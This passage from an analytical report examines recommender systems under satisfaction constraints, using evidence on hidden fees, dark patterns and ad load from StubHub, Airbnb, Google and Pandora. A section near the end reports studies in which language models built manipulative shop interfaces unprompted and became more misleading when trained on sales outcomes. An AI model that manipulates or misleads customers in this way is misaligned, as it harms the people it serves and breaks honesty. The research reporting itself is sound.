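Personalisation makes this worse, because it determines which customers end up in the badly served quarter. Suppose C earns $1.50 from the quarter of customers who give in most easily to sales pressure and $1.10 from everyone else, which still averages $1.20. The most profitable policy that meets the floor on average satisfaction shows C to those customers on every visit, and earns $1.125 on average. Maximising a weighted sum can lead to the same policy, but managers are more likely to assume that a floor protects every customer.

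A multiplier penalises violations but does not prevent them. *Learning When to Act* (2026) uses simulated control tasks to compare a multiplier with a rule that overrides unsafe actions. On a four-rotor drone, the controller trained with the multiplier had a violation rate of 35%, while the one with the rule had none, by construction. *Constraint-Aware Generative Re-ranking for Multi-Objective Optimization in Advertising Feeds* (2026) applies strict limits to a live service by building business rules into the step that assembles the feed. In an A/B test, every feed followed the rules, and revenue per thousand impressions rose by 6.8%.

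A program can check such rules exactly, but it can only predict satisfaction. With a correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers, many people would be dissatisfied even if every prediction met the floor. A firm that wants to protect each person may do better to ban version C. It can also set a separate floor, with its own multiplier, for each group of users if it can identify the groups and collect enough answers from each.

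### The shadow price

Raising the average floor from 0.70 to 0.71 increases the share of users who see A from 75% to 77.5% and cuts revenue from $1.05 to $1.045. The shadow price is therefore 0.005/0.01, or $0.50 per unit of satisfaction. This equals the multiplier λ at which A and C tie, so a system that adjusts λ also estimates the shadow price of its floor. A floor below 0.40 would cost nothing, because C already meets it.

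With a per-user floor, the cost rises in jumps. Raising the floor from 0.70 to 0.71 rules out B and costs the shop three cents a visit, but raising it further to 0.80 adds no cost.

The revenue that Yang and colleagues gave up for each extra click at Pinterest is also a rough shadow price. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan (2026) found in *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* that showing six advertisements per search instead of one at an Android app store raised revenue per user by 43% and cut app installs by up to 5%. On average, revenue therefore rose by at least 8.6% for each 1% of installs lost. This ratio varied widely between searches, since extra advertisements earned no additional revenue on searches where advertisements rarely led to installs.

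These costs are measured in short-run revenue. If satisfied customers come back more often, a floor costs less in the long run and may even increase revenue.

### Floors over a sequence of recommendations

A video feed shows one item after another, and each affects what the user does next. Constrained reinforcement learning therefore applies the floor to a running total. The system learns a policy, a rule for choosing the next video from what it knows about the user so far, that solves

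maximise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, subject to the same sum for each other signal being at least its floor

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards from successive videos, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. At γ = 0.95, a response twenty videos ahead counts about 36% as much as an immediate one.

In *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023) applied this approach at Kuaishou. The main reward was watch time, with limits meant to protect interactions such as shares, downloads and comments. The usual method adds all the signals together, with a multiplier on each, and trains a single critic (a model that predicts the total future reward). But every view produces some watch time, whereas in a public data set of 68 million video impressions only 0.24% led to a comment and 0.048% to a press of the "hate" button, so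 the rare signals have little effect on the sum. In an offline test on that data set, compared with a copy of the existing policy, the usual method raised estimated watch time by 1.7% but also raised "hate" responses by 28%. Training a separate critic for each signal reduced "hate" responses by 8.5%.

Cai and colleagues also split the training into two stages. They first trained a policy to maximise interactions alone, then trained a watch-time policy that must stay close to it. With one protected signal, the target for the final policy is

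chance of showing a video ∝ chance under the interaction policy × exp(A/λ)

where A is the extra watch time expected from that video. Suppose the interaction policy would show video 1 with a chance of 60% and video 2 with a chance of 40%, and A is 0 for video 1 and 1 for video 2. At λ = 1, the final policy shows video 2 64% of the time. At λ = 5 it does so 45% of the time, because a larger multiplier keeps it closer to the interaction policy.

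In a live test, the models trained for a couple of days and then ran for one day against the platform's existing ranker:

| Method | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One combined reward | +0.31% | −0.71% | +0.15% | −1.31% |
| Interactions only | +0.12% | +5.01% | +1.95% | −0.10% |
| Two stages | +0.38% | +3.38% | +1.73% | −0.62% |

The two-stage policy did better than the combined reward on all four measures. The platform treats changes of 0.1% in watch time and 1% in interactions as statistically significant, so the drop in comments was not significant. But the method doesn't check whether a signal has reached a particular level. It keeps the policy near one that is good for interactions, and engineers still choose λ by hand. A tighter limit isn't always safer, because in the offline tests interactions fell both when λ was too small and when it was too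 large.

Later systems, such as the one Chang and colleagues built at YouTube, work directly with the required level. Searching for all the weights together becomes slow as the number of measures grows, so YouTube's live system sets them one at a time. This is reasonable when the measures are nearly unrelated, and reversing the order of two measures did not change the weight of the first.

Spotify's method, in *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems*, updates the multiplier within a single playlist. After k of K tracks, with a target of T designated tracks in the whole playlist,

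λ = λ₀ × exp(−η × (designated tracks so far − kT/K))

Suppose a ten-track playlist needs three designated tracks, λ₀ is 1 and η is 0.5. If the first track isn't a designated one, λ rises to 1.16. If it is, λ falls to 0.70 and the next choice depends more on what the listener is likely to play. In offline tests, the method placed designated tracks slightly more often in first position and less often after that. In the live test, skips rose by 0.16%, compared with 0.42% with fixed weights, and listening time did not fall. Spotify applied the floor to an undisclosed category of content, so the test shows that the control method works but not how much a satisfaction floor would worsen other metrics.

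### Guardrails at launch

Many firms apply floors only when they decide whether to release a change. A guardrail metric must not get worse by more than a set amount, the non-inferiority margin. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's rule, which recommends a launch only if at least one target metric has significantly improved, every guardrail metric has passed, no metric has significantly worsened, and checks on the experiment itself have found no fault. A guardrail metric passes only if there is evidence that any loss is smaller than the margin.

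A common alternative is to launch if the confidence interval for the change in satisfaction includes zero. Alcain, Kang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neutral Is Not Free* why this is a poor safeguard. The three invented tests below have the same estimate, a 0.3% fall in satisfaction, and differ only in precision.

| Standard error | 95% interval | "Includes zero" rule | Margin of 1% | Expected loss |
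|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.50% to −0.10% | Block | Pass | 0.30% |
| 0.3% | −0.89% to +0.29% | Launch | Pass | 0.32% |
| 1.0% | −2.26% to +1.66% | Launch | Fail | 0.57% |

Under the "includes zero" rule, a team would block the change whose harm is known to be small and launch the one that might lower satisfaction by 2%. A team can also pass a harmful change by running a test too small to detect the harm.

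The last column is the measure that Alcain and colleagues, at Meta, propose instead. It averages the loss over all plausible true effects and counts any gain as zero:

expected loss = e × φ(m/e) − m × Φ(−m/e)

Here m is the estimated change, e is its standard error, φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A threshold of 1% reproduced an expert committee's decisions on all 17 past experiments. When each decision was predicted from the rest, 16 matched. This is a small test because the committee had blocked only three of the experiments, and it measures agreement with the committee rather than protection of users.

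Adding guardrails makes it harder to launch any change. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, its chance of passing all ten is 11%. Schultzberg and colleagues recommend dividing the permitted 20% risk of wrongly rejecting a good change among the guardrails and the target metrics. With ten guardrails, each test then needs a 98% chance of passing a harmless change, which takes about 2.3 times as many users as an 80% chance. Doubling a margin cuts the required number of users to a quarter, so there is a temptation to set wide margins. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* notes that medical researchers may do this to avoid the cost of very large trials.

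Some firms treat a failed guardrail as a warning. *AgentX* (2026) describes AI agents that run and judge A/B tests of recommender systems. A change that fails a guardrail goes to a human reviewer. The agents also combine several business goals into one lifetime-value score. If reviewers let a gain in that score outweigh a fall in satisfaction, satisfaction no longer has a floor and is again one term in a weighted sum.

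### How small losses add up

A margin limits the loss from one launch but not from a series of them. If twenty launches each lower satisfaction by 0.3%, the total loss is 5.8%, even though each may have passed a 1% guardrail. No single test measures the total, because each accepted change becomes part of the control version for the next. *AutoLR* (2026), which describes automated development of recommender systems, warns that an accepted result that can't be reproduced affects every later experiment in this way.

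In medicine, this problem is called biocreep. *A victim of its own progress* describes how one trial may find drug B no worse than drug A, and another may find drug C no worse than B, without anyone comparing C with A or a placebo. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* adds that when 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting a drug can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%, because switching makes the groups more alike. Users who clear their cookies have the same effect on an A/B test, which hides benefits when the test is for improvement and harm when it is a guardrail test.

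Repeated attempts make the losses larger because, as Alcain and colleagues point out, teams revise and retest a change until a version passes, and some versions pass by luck.

One remedy is to compare against a fixed baseline. Drug trials can do this by tying the margin to the original placebo trials, and a shop can use a long holdback, as with trust surveys. Suppose the shop will accept a total loss of 1% a year over twenty launches. Dividing that equally gives each launch a margin of 0.05%, which takes 400 times as many users to test as a margin of 1%. A holdback needs only enough users to detect the total loss of 1%.

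Strict guardrails also block some good changes. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), from Netflix, recommends judging a launch rule by estimating the total effect it would have had on the outcome that matters if the firm had applied it to all its past experiments. A shop could choose its guardrail margins the same way.

### Noisy measures and impossible floors

The shop in the first example can only estimate average satisfaction, and its estimate can be above the floor when the true average is below it. If 525 users answer a yes-or-no question and 70% say they are satisfied, the standard error is 0.02. To be reasonably sure that true satisfaction is at least 0.70, the shop has to aim for about 0.74. At a shadow price of 0.5, this buffer of 0.04 costs two cents a visit, as much as the shop gained by choosing an average floor over a per-user one. Four times as many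 answers would halve the buffer and its cost.

More data won't remove errors in the models that predict satisfaction. YouTube's recalculated weights, for example, still left the secondary measure lower in live use by more than the margin of error, so a floor can be met in the software's estimate but not in live use. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026), one version of a recommender improved some predicted-reward scores without a significant change in live engagement. A floor, like a weight, therefore needs to be checked against survey answers that the ranker hasn't used.

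A floor can also be impossible to meet. If the shop requires satisfaction of 0.90 and its best page reaches only 0.80, λ rises by 0.08 every round indefinitely. The shop always shows A, and in a larger catalogue the revenue term would soon stop mattering. Spotify's mathematical guarantee applies only when some playlist can meet the target. Engineers can cap λ, but the system will then miss the floor, and they won't notice unless they monitor both numbers. If λ keeps rising, the firm probably needs better products or pages, because changing the ranking can't close the gap.

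### The sleep-reminder experiment

A firm may also try to protect users with a warning or reminder, without changing the recommender's objective. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment in which this had the opposite of its intended effect.

The experiment took place on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform added a bonus to these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The bonus ended for each user once a reminder appeared in their feed. Everyone else kept the ordinary ranking. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 users from each group.

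About 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group, and total use was 2.18% higher. These averages include the many people who never received a reminder. Among users who received one because of the bonus, the estimated rise in late-night use was 93%.

Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign, but the gain in total use faded after about six weeks. The bonus had changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos that a typical user receives in a day.

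Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender learned from the campaign. Previously, it rarely showed celebrity videos to some people who would have enjoyed them, so it collected little data that could correct the mistake. The bonus led it to show them these videos, they watched, and later updates favoured related content.

Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of gaming videos in recommendations was 3.9% higher in the treatment group than in the control group. The share of anime was 2.5% higher, and the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign gained the most. People also watched a larger fraction of what the system recommended. If the reminders had simply advertised celebrity entertainment, that increase should have followed the same pattern, but it didn't. Viewing of live streams, which the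 experiment's ranking change did not cover, stayed the same. This counts against the idea that the reminders made people fonder of the whole platform, although Luo and colleagues can't fully exclude it.

Learning by the recommender is a plausible explanation, but some of the evidence fits it poorly. The share of celebrity videos was only 0.6% higher after the campaign, a much smaller gain than for gaming. Extra late-night viewing could have changed the mix of videos on its own if people watch more gaming videos at night. The theory also predicts the largest changes among people who had seen a moderate amount of celebrity content before. The estimates fit this prediction, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

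The experiment didn't measure sleep or well-being, so it can't show that the extra viewing left people worse off. It does show that the campaign failed at its stated aim, which a count of reminders delivered would have missed. To put that aim into the objective, the platform could set a ceiling on late-night use and rank videos by

predicted engagement − λ × predicted late-night minutes

with λ rising whenever use between 1 and 5 a.m. exceeded the ceiling. Videos that kept people up would then lose rank, including any that the system had discovered through the reminders. The experiment did not test this version, so its effect on sleep and its cost in revenue are unknown.

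## Hidden fees and manipulative design: evidence from purchases

A satisfaction floor reduces revenue only if the designs it rules out would have earned more. Purchases give the clearest evidence of how much more, because a shop can change when customers learn the price without changing the product or the price itself.

### The StubHub experiment

StubHub, an American website for reselling concert and sports tickets, charges buyers a fee of about 15%, plus any delivery charge. From 2013 it included these in every price it displayed. In August 2015 it tested hidden fees, which are mandatory charges that customers learn about only late in a purchase. Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2018) analysed the results in *Price Salience and Product Choice*.

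Over ten days, software randomly split several million visitors into two halves. One half saw full prices from the start, with notices that these included all fees. The other half saw the sellers' prices and learned the total only when they reviewed their order at checkout. A ticket that a seller listed at $100 appeared as $115 to the first group and $100 to the second, but buyers in both groups paid $115.

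| Measure | Effect of hiding the fees |
|---|---|
| Revenue per visitor over ten days | +20.6% |
| Chance of buying at least once | +14.1% |
| Seats bought per visitor | +11.4% |
| Spending per buyer | +5.4% |
| Price per seat, among buyers | +5.7% |
| Seats per buyer | −2.3% |

Revenue rose by more than the number of buyers because people also chose more expensive seats. A 15% fee adds $15 to a $100 ticket and $45 to a $300 one, so hiding it makes the price difference look $30 smaller than it is. Buyers who faced hidden fees were more likely to choose rows A to D. Blake and colleagues attribute at least 28% of the extra revenue to such upgrades. The true share is probably higher, because the extra buyers attracted by the low displayed prices tended to buy cheap tickets, which pulls down the group's average ticket price.

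StubHub's records also show that the surprise came on the final page, where the hidden-fee group first saw the total. In that group, 28.0% of visitors clicked on a ticket, compared with 23.6% of the others, but only 18.5% of those who reached the final page completed the purchase, compared with 33.4%. Sales still rose, which implies that about twice as many people reached that page. Fewer than a quarter of the hidden-fee group went back to look for something cheaper, and those who did had to work out the fee again for every listing.

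An earlier test, in 2012, supports the result. StubHub showed full prices for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer matches and hid the fees for the rest. Visitors were about 12% less likely to buy tickets to the matches with full prices, although the difference was not quite statistically significant. In the 2015 test, one group may have bought tickets that the other would have bought later. This could not have affected the 2012 result, because all the buyers for a match saw the same version.

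### Do customers learn?

Hiding StubHub's fees raised revenue by 21.5% among people with no recorded earlier visit, by 21.8% among those with one to nine earlier visits, and by 15.1% among those with ten or more. The last group made up 6% of the sample, and its estimate has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so the lower figure doesn't establish that frequent visitors are harder to mislead. The results also don't show how people respond to long experience of hidden fees, because StubHub had displayed full prices for the previous two years and its regular visitors had good reason to believe the first price they saw.

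Purchases after the test are better evidence on whether buyers learn to allow for hidden fees. On 1 September 2015, StubHub hid the fees from everyone. Over the next three months, buyers who had already encountered hidden fees during the test spent as much per purchase as buyers encountering them for the first time. If one encounter taught people to allow for the fee, the first group should have spent less.

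### Whether buyers came back

By the lifetime-value calculation given earlier, the departure rate would have to rise by 21% to cancel a 21% gain in revenue. But among people who bought during the test, those who faced hidden fees were 3.3% less likely to leave StubHub over the next twelve months.

Blake and colleagues urge caution about this result. Someone who buys a ticket learns about the fee, but also learns that the ticket arrives on time and gets them through the gate, which may be why they return. The two groups of buyers also differed from the start, because one included people who would not have bought at the full price. To avoid this problem, the researchers compared people who had logged in before the test began, whether or not they later bought. The difference in return rates shrank to 0.65% and was no longer statistically significant. However, these people already had a strong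 attachment to StubHub, so they may have been unusually forgiving.

A larger problem is that the whole site switched to hidden fees on 1 September, so both groups faced them for almost all of the twelve months. The comparison therefore measures the effect of facing hidden fees a few days sooner, and provides almost no evidence on how a year of hidden fees compares with a year of full prices. Buyers in the control group, who had just read notices promising that prices included everything, may even have resented the change more. Any loss of trust common to both groups would cancel out. To detect it, StubHub would have had to keep some buyers on full prices for the year.

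The test could have missed other effects. A customer who complains to friends can put off future visitors in either group, so damage to StubHub's reputation would not appear as a difference between the groups. StubHub also had no reliable way to follow people who neither bought nor logged in, and the angriest visitors may be among them. Google searches for Ticketmaster and SeatGeek did not clearly fall after the switch, which suggests that StubHub's extra sales did not come mainly from these rivals, though searches are a rough guide to sales.

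A partial check comes from May 2025, when a US rule required all sellers of live-event tickets to show full prices. Briefing.com's *Story Stocks* (2025) reports StubHub's estimate that this would cause a one-time 10% hit to the North American resale market. The 2015 experiment implies that a site would lose about 17% of its revenue if it stopped hiding its fees. The market may have lost less because no rival could undercut StubHub with a misleading price, but the figures measure different things, and a company with slowing growth has a reason to blame a regulation. StubHub's *Letter to Stockholders* says that the value of tickets sold still grew by 6% in 2025, or 18% without the previous year's Taylor Swift tour. StubHub could evidently grow while showing full prices when its rivals had to show them too. Neither its estimate nor its sales growth isolates any gain in trust.

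### How a bandit would find the hidden fee

A shop can end up hiding fees even if nobody intends to deceive customers. Suppose engineers let a bandit algorithm vary several page elements, including the step at which the fee appears. Suppose also that when visitors see full prices, 3% of them buy and spend $100 each, so revenue is $3.00 per visitor. If hiding the fee has the effects that StubHub measured, 3.42% buy and spend $105.42 each, which raises revenue to $3.61 per visitor.

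The bandit uses Thompson sampling, as Amazon's page ranker does, so each version's share of traffic roughly matches the probability, given the data so far, that it is the better one. If the results so far match the true averages, and all buyers who see the same version spend the same amount, traffic shifts as follows.

| Visitors to each version so far | Share of the next visitors who get hidden fees |
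|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 77% |
| 5,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

At StubHub's traffic, 20,000 visitors would arrive within a few hours. Suppose each visitor shown hidden fees also costs the shop $1 in sales over the following year. Hiding fees is then worth $2.61 per visitor, less than showing full prices, but the bandit still moves traffic towards hidden fees as before because the loss hasn't happened yet.

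A satisfaction term could stop this if it used a signal the shop observes immediately, such as orders people abandon when they see the total. At StubHub's checkout rates, hiding the fee adds about nine abandoned orders per 100 visitors, so a penalty of $6.70 per abandoned order would cancel the gain. Not letting the bandit choose the fee's position would be simpler and would work at any traffic level.

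Hidden fees can also spread without an algorithm. Airbnb lets hosts add a cleaning fee to the nightly price, and for years guests in most countries learned of it late in the booking. Thrifty Traveler (2022) reports that when complaints mounted in October 2022, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, replied that the fees "were never intentionally designed".

### When Airbnb showed its fees

In January 2019, after pressure from the European Commission, Airbnb began including cleaning fees in the search prices it showed to visitors from the European Union. Visitors elsewhere still saw prices without them. *Cleanin' It Up* (Tran, Madio and colleagues, 2025) studied how hosts responded.

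About 27% of London listings never charged a cleaning fee. Their hosts tended to be less professional and, the researchers argue, based their prices on what similar places nearby seemed to cost. Suppose such a host charges £100 a night and a neighbour charges £95 plus a £40 cleaning fee, or £105 a night over a four-night stay. The host appears £5 more expensive than the neighbour until the fee is shown, which reveals that the host is £5 cheaper and has room to charge more.

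Tran and colleagues ranked the London listings by how much more affordable the change made them look, then used about a million monthly records from 2018 and 2019 to compare the top quarter with the rest. Hosts in the top quarter raised their prices by 6–7% more than the others, beginning immediately. The researchers found no such adjustment in New York, where fees stayed hidden, or among "Superhosts", whom Airbnb recognises for their record. Hosts of listings with many European guests cut their cleaning fees, but only by about £0.65, or 1–1.5%. An earlier version, *Transparency of Add-On Fees on Peer-to-Peer Platforms*, estimated the cut at 2–4% and the price rise at 5–6%.

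So hidden fees had misled some sellers too. Hosts with honest prices had been charging less than guests would have paid, and guests lost those bargains when the fees were shown. The bargains existed only because hosts had misjudged the competition, so losing them doesn't justify hiding fees. But a firm can't forecast the effect of full prices from a test on buyers alone, because sellers react too. A host sets one price for all guests, so hosts will hardly react to a test that covers a small share of guests. StubHub's sellers also reacted, listing relatively more front-row tickets after the site hid its fees.

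The Airbnb study has no randomly assigned groups and measures prices rather than trust or repeat bookings, so it cannot show whether guests who saw full prices became more loyal.

### Mild and aggressive manipulation

Hidden fees are a type of manipulative design, often called a dark pattern, that steers people into choices they would not make if the options were clear. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested several dark patterns on large samples of American consumers.

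In their first experiment, participants answered a survey and were then offered a data-protection and identity-theft plan. They believed that accepting would cost them their own money, but nobody paid, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards. A control group could simply accept or decline. The mild design labelled acceptance as the recommended option and made refusal take extra steps. The aggressive design added screens of information that people had to wait through and a confusingly worded final question.

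Strahilevitz (2022) presented the results to California's privacy agency. The last column counts people who abandoned the experiment as having refused.

| Design | Accepted the plan | Accepted, counting those who quit as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11% | 11% |
| Mild manipulation | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive manipulation | 42% | 37% |

The gap between the two columns implies that about 12% of people shown the aggressive design quit before the end, compared with about 4% of those shown the mild one. On a real site, these would be customers who close the page. Even so, the aggressive design sold more than three times as many plans as the plain choice, so an algorithm optimised only for sign-ups would select it.

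The researchers also asked participants about their mood, how free they had felt to refuse, and whether they had any comments. The mild design more than doubled sign-ups without the strong backlash that the aggressive one provoked, and less educated people were significantly more likely than others to give in to it. A firm that relies on complaints or average satisfaction to detect manipulation can therefore miss a mild design that mainly harms the customers least able to spot it, which is a reason to set separate minimum welfare standards for different groups.

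People gave these answers minutes after the offer, before anyone could have received a bill. Those who signed up by mistake might become angry when they see the first charge, so the calm reaction to the mild design doesn't show that they would stay as customers.

In the second experiment, hiding information, asking trick questions and making it laborious to refuse were particularly effective. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) found a similar pattern in a field experiment on cookie-consent notices. Participants installed a browser extension that randomly varied the notices they saw while browsing. They accepted all cookies more than half the time even without manipulation. Putting the other options behind an extra click raised acceptance the most, while designs that changed only the notice's appearance had smaller effects.

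The University of Chicago's *Designed to Deceive* concludes that knowing about manipulative designs is not enough for people to resist them. It describes an experiment that tested this on a simulated streaming service, using designs that led people to give up more personal data than they wanted to. The conclusion is consistent with the evidence from StubHub, where buyers who had already encountered the fee once did not spend less the next time.

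### Interfaces and sales pitches written by AI

Language models can write new designs, whereas the bandit in the earlier example could only choose from versions engineers had made. The models also produce manipulative designs without being asked. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, had four models build 1,080 parts of shop websites, such as carts, deal banners and cancellation pages. Designers checked each one by hand.

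| Instructions to the model | Components with at least one manipulative design |
|---|---|
| No goal | 52.5% |
| Nine business goals, such as a high conversion rate | 68.3% |
| Seven usability rules, such as clear feedback | 46.7% |

None of the business goals mentioned deception. All 72 deal banners contained a manipulative design, as did 82% of the membership cancellation pages. Some of those pages offered only a button to pause the membership, and several shopping carts gave the customer no way to remove an item.

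The overall rate of 55.8% should be discounted somewhat because the definition is broad. About a fifth of the instances were colours chosen to encourage action, such as a red button, and the cookie experiment suggests that purely visual tricks have less effect than hidden options. The rise of 16 percentage points under business goals is stronger evidence, since the designers applied the same definition throughout. Part of the rise could still come from the method, because the designers read each model's explanation of its choices, and an explanation that mentions boosting sales may make an ordinary button look manipulative.

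Chen and colleagues then tried to reduce manipulative design with better instructions, using two of the models and six kinds of component. With twelve rules based on human values, including users' welfare, trust and informed consent, the share of manipulative components fell from 54.2% to 38.9%, but the differences between the sets of instructions weren't statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for the whole improvement, going from 22 manipulative components out of 36 to 11, while DeepSeek-V3 stayed at 17. A firm that adds a line about user welfare to its prompt therefore still has to inspect the components the model generates.

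Training a model on sales results adds further pressure. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models write sales pitches for electronics from Amazon's product descriptions. Each model wrote two pitches per product, and another language model played twenty customers who chose between them. The researchers trained each model on the pitch most customers preferred. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. A separate model then checked the pitches for claims that the product description did not support.

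| Model and training | Gain in win rate over the untrained model | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches | +6.3 points | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | +5.9 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | +0.1 points | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | +0.5 points | 0.91% | 1.27% |

Misrepresentation increased slightly in all four cases, by at most about half a percentage point, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The paper's headline figures, a 6.3% rise in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, come from different training methods. Qwen's misleading pitches also increased most in the case where its sales hardly improved, so customers' preference for false claims can't be the whole explanation.

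The sales gain carried over to people, who preferred one trained Llama model's pitches to the untrained version's in 56% of 925 comparisons. But neither the simulated customers nor these participants received a product, so nobody could return one or write a bad review. Like the bandit, the training process rewarded sales without any data on what happened after the purchase.

### Is deception punished later?

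The evidence doesn't support the general claim, often made by managers who favour honest design, that deception costs a firm more in the end. In its experiment with hidden fees, StubHub gained about a fifth in revenue and found no sign that more customers left. It hid its fees from everyone within days. Because StubHub kept nobody on full prices for comparison, the experiment can't rule out a slow, unnoticed loss of customers, but that possibility isn't evidence that one occurred.

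Deception does hurt some firms. *Airbnb knows you're mad about surprise cleaning fees* (Botros, 2022) reports that Airbnb responded to customer complaints with a plan to let people search by total cost before taxes. Europeans had begun to see full prices nearly four years earlier, and the complaints don't show how many bookings Airbnb lost in the meantime. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, the aggressive design drove people away within minutes.

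Customers seem most likely to punish a company for hiding fees when they notice it, buy often enough for their departure to matter, and can find a more honest rival. Ticket buyers in 2015 fit this description poorly. Two-thirds of StubHub's visitors had no recorded earlier visit, and of eleven other online marketplaces that Blake and colleagues checked in 2018, eight revealed their fees late and only SeatGeek showed them all at the start. A grocery service whose customers order every week has more to lose, especially if a competitor advertises full prices.

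A firm that runs longer tests or forecasts lifetime value better will therefore drop some manipulative designs but keep those that are profitable even in the long run. If it wants to remove those too, it must do so for its users' sake and accept the lost revenue.

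## How much advertising users will bear

Users of an ad-funded service give it their attention instead of money, so economists treat ad load, the amount of advertising per hour of use or per item of content, as an implicit price. Software can keep ad load at different levels for different groups of users for years, which has allowed much longer experiments on advertising than on hidden fees.

Suppose a service plays a advertisements per hour, earns p from each, and people use it for h hours. Then

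advertising revenue = p × a × h

If the service raises a by 10% and people use it 0.7% less, revenue rises by 9.2%. The elasticity of use to ad load is the percentage fall in use divided by the percentage rise in ad load, here 0.07. Extra advertisements increase revenue if p stays the same and the elasticity is below 1. But many advertisers pay only for clicks, so p falls if people stop looking at the advertisements, and revenue can fall even if no users leave. Google's experiments mainly measured how people learn to ignore advertisements, while Pandora's measured how much less they use the service.

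### Learning to ignore advertisements on Google

Google's engineers call a lasting fall in people's willingness to click on advertisements "ads blindness", and a lasting rise "ads sightedness". Both are hard to isolate because changing the ad load also has an immediate effect on clicks, which varies with the season and with other changes to the site. Hohnhold and colleagues, in Google's search advertising group, found it basically impossible to correct for that variation statistically, so they redesigned the experiment.

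They showed one group of browsers a new ad load, typically for about three months, while a control group kept the old one. They then showed both groups the same ads, so any difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned earlier. To measure this learning without waiting until the end, they also gave the new ad load to a fresh random set of browsers each day and compared these with the browsers that had seen it throughout, on the same principle as the staggered groups described earlier.

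*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) found that across ten changes to ad load and ranking, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, at roughly the same speed each time. Whether it rose or fell depended on the quality of the ads they had seen, measured by how relevant an ad was and how good a page it led to. A model based on quality could predict the effect of many changes, though it did worse on changes to page design.

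Google applied these findings to the auction that decides which advertisements appear. Internal slides from Google (2023), an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case over search, show the form of the score:

score = bid × predicted click rate − β

Here β is a deduction for the blindness that Google expects the advertisement to cause. Suppose one advertiser bids $2 per click for an advertisement with a 5% chance of a click, worth 10 cents on average each time it is shown. Another bids $6 for one with a 2% chance, worth 12 cents. If β is 1 cent for the $2 bid and 4 cents for the $6 bid, the $2 bid wins by 9 cents to 8. A large enough β keeps an advertisement off the page. In effect, β is a satisfaction term in a weighted sum, but Google sets it "to maximize long term revenue", so it protects users only as far as doing so increases that revenue.

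### The cut in Google's mobile advertising

Google reduced the ad load on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years because it had found that ads had strong long-term effects on smartphone users. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the change had a positive effect on both user experience and the business.

The size of the long-run revenue gain is less certain. The full paper, as quoted in *Banner Ads Considered Harmful* by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, estimated the gain in advance. Gwern notes that the paper does not report how much more people searched. In one of the launches that made up the cut in advertising, clicks per advertisement rose by about 18%. With that rise, and everything else unchanged, halving the number of advertisements would require 69% more searches to keep revenue level. Gwern concludes that searches rose by roughly 50–70%.

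That conclusion is almost certainly wrong. It combines the click rate from a single launch with the reduction from the whole series, and assumes each click earned the same as before. Google's experiments found no statistically significant learned effect on the number of users or on how many tasks each user brought to the search engine. The advertisements Google removed had probably earned little. If they had brought in 10% of revenue, users could have made up the loss by clicking 11% more often on the remaining ones.

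The Google slides describe another reduction, called Melting Pot, in which stricter quality charges greatly reduced the ad load. Revenue per thousand views fell sharply and took several weeks to recover, and total revenue took several months to recover, so a two-week test would have shown a large loss. People also searched about 0.4% more. The slides don't give the size of any final gain in revenue, so they show that Google could afford better advertising but not that it profited from it.

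### Twenty-one months at Pandora

Pandora, an American internet radio service, interrupts its free music with unskippable audio advertisements. From June 2014 to April 2016, it randomly assigned each listener to one of nine ad loads, which stayed the same throughout. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed data on almost 35 million listeners in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*. One of the four researchers, David Reiley, worked for Pandora's parent company, and Pandora allowed publication on condition that the researchers didn't discuss what its policy should be.

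Each of the nine groups had three, four or six breaks an hour, with one advertisement per break, two, or alternately one and two. Listeners heard fewer advertisements than these numbers imply, because the experiment covered only Pandora's mobile apps, which accounted for about 80% of listening, and Pandora often had no suitable advertisement to fill a slot. The table shows four of the groups and the control group. Its last column multiplies ads per hour by relative listening.

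| Breaks per hour × ads per break | Ads heard per hour | Listening in the final month (control = 100) | Total ads heard (lightest load = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 1 | 2.74 | 101.8 | 100 |
| 4 × 1 | 3.08 | 101.1 | 112 |
| 4 × 1.5 (control) | 3.63 | 100.0 | 130 |
| 4 × 2 | 4.25 | 98.2 | 150 |
| 6 × 2 | 5.02 | 97.1 | 175 |

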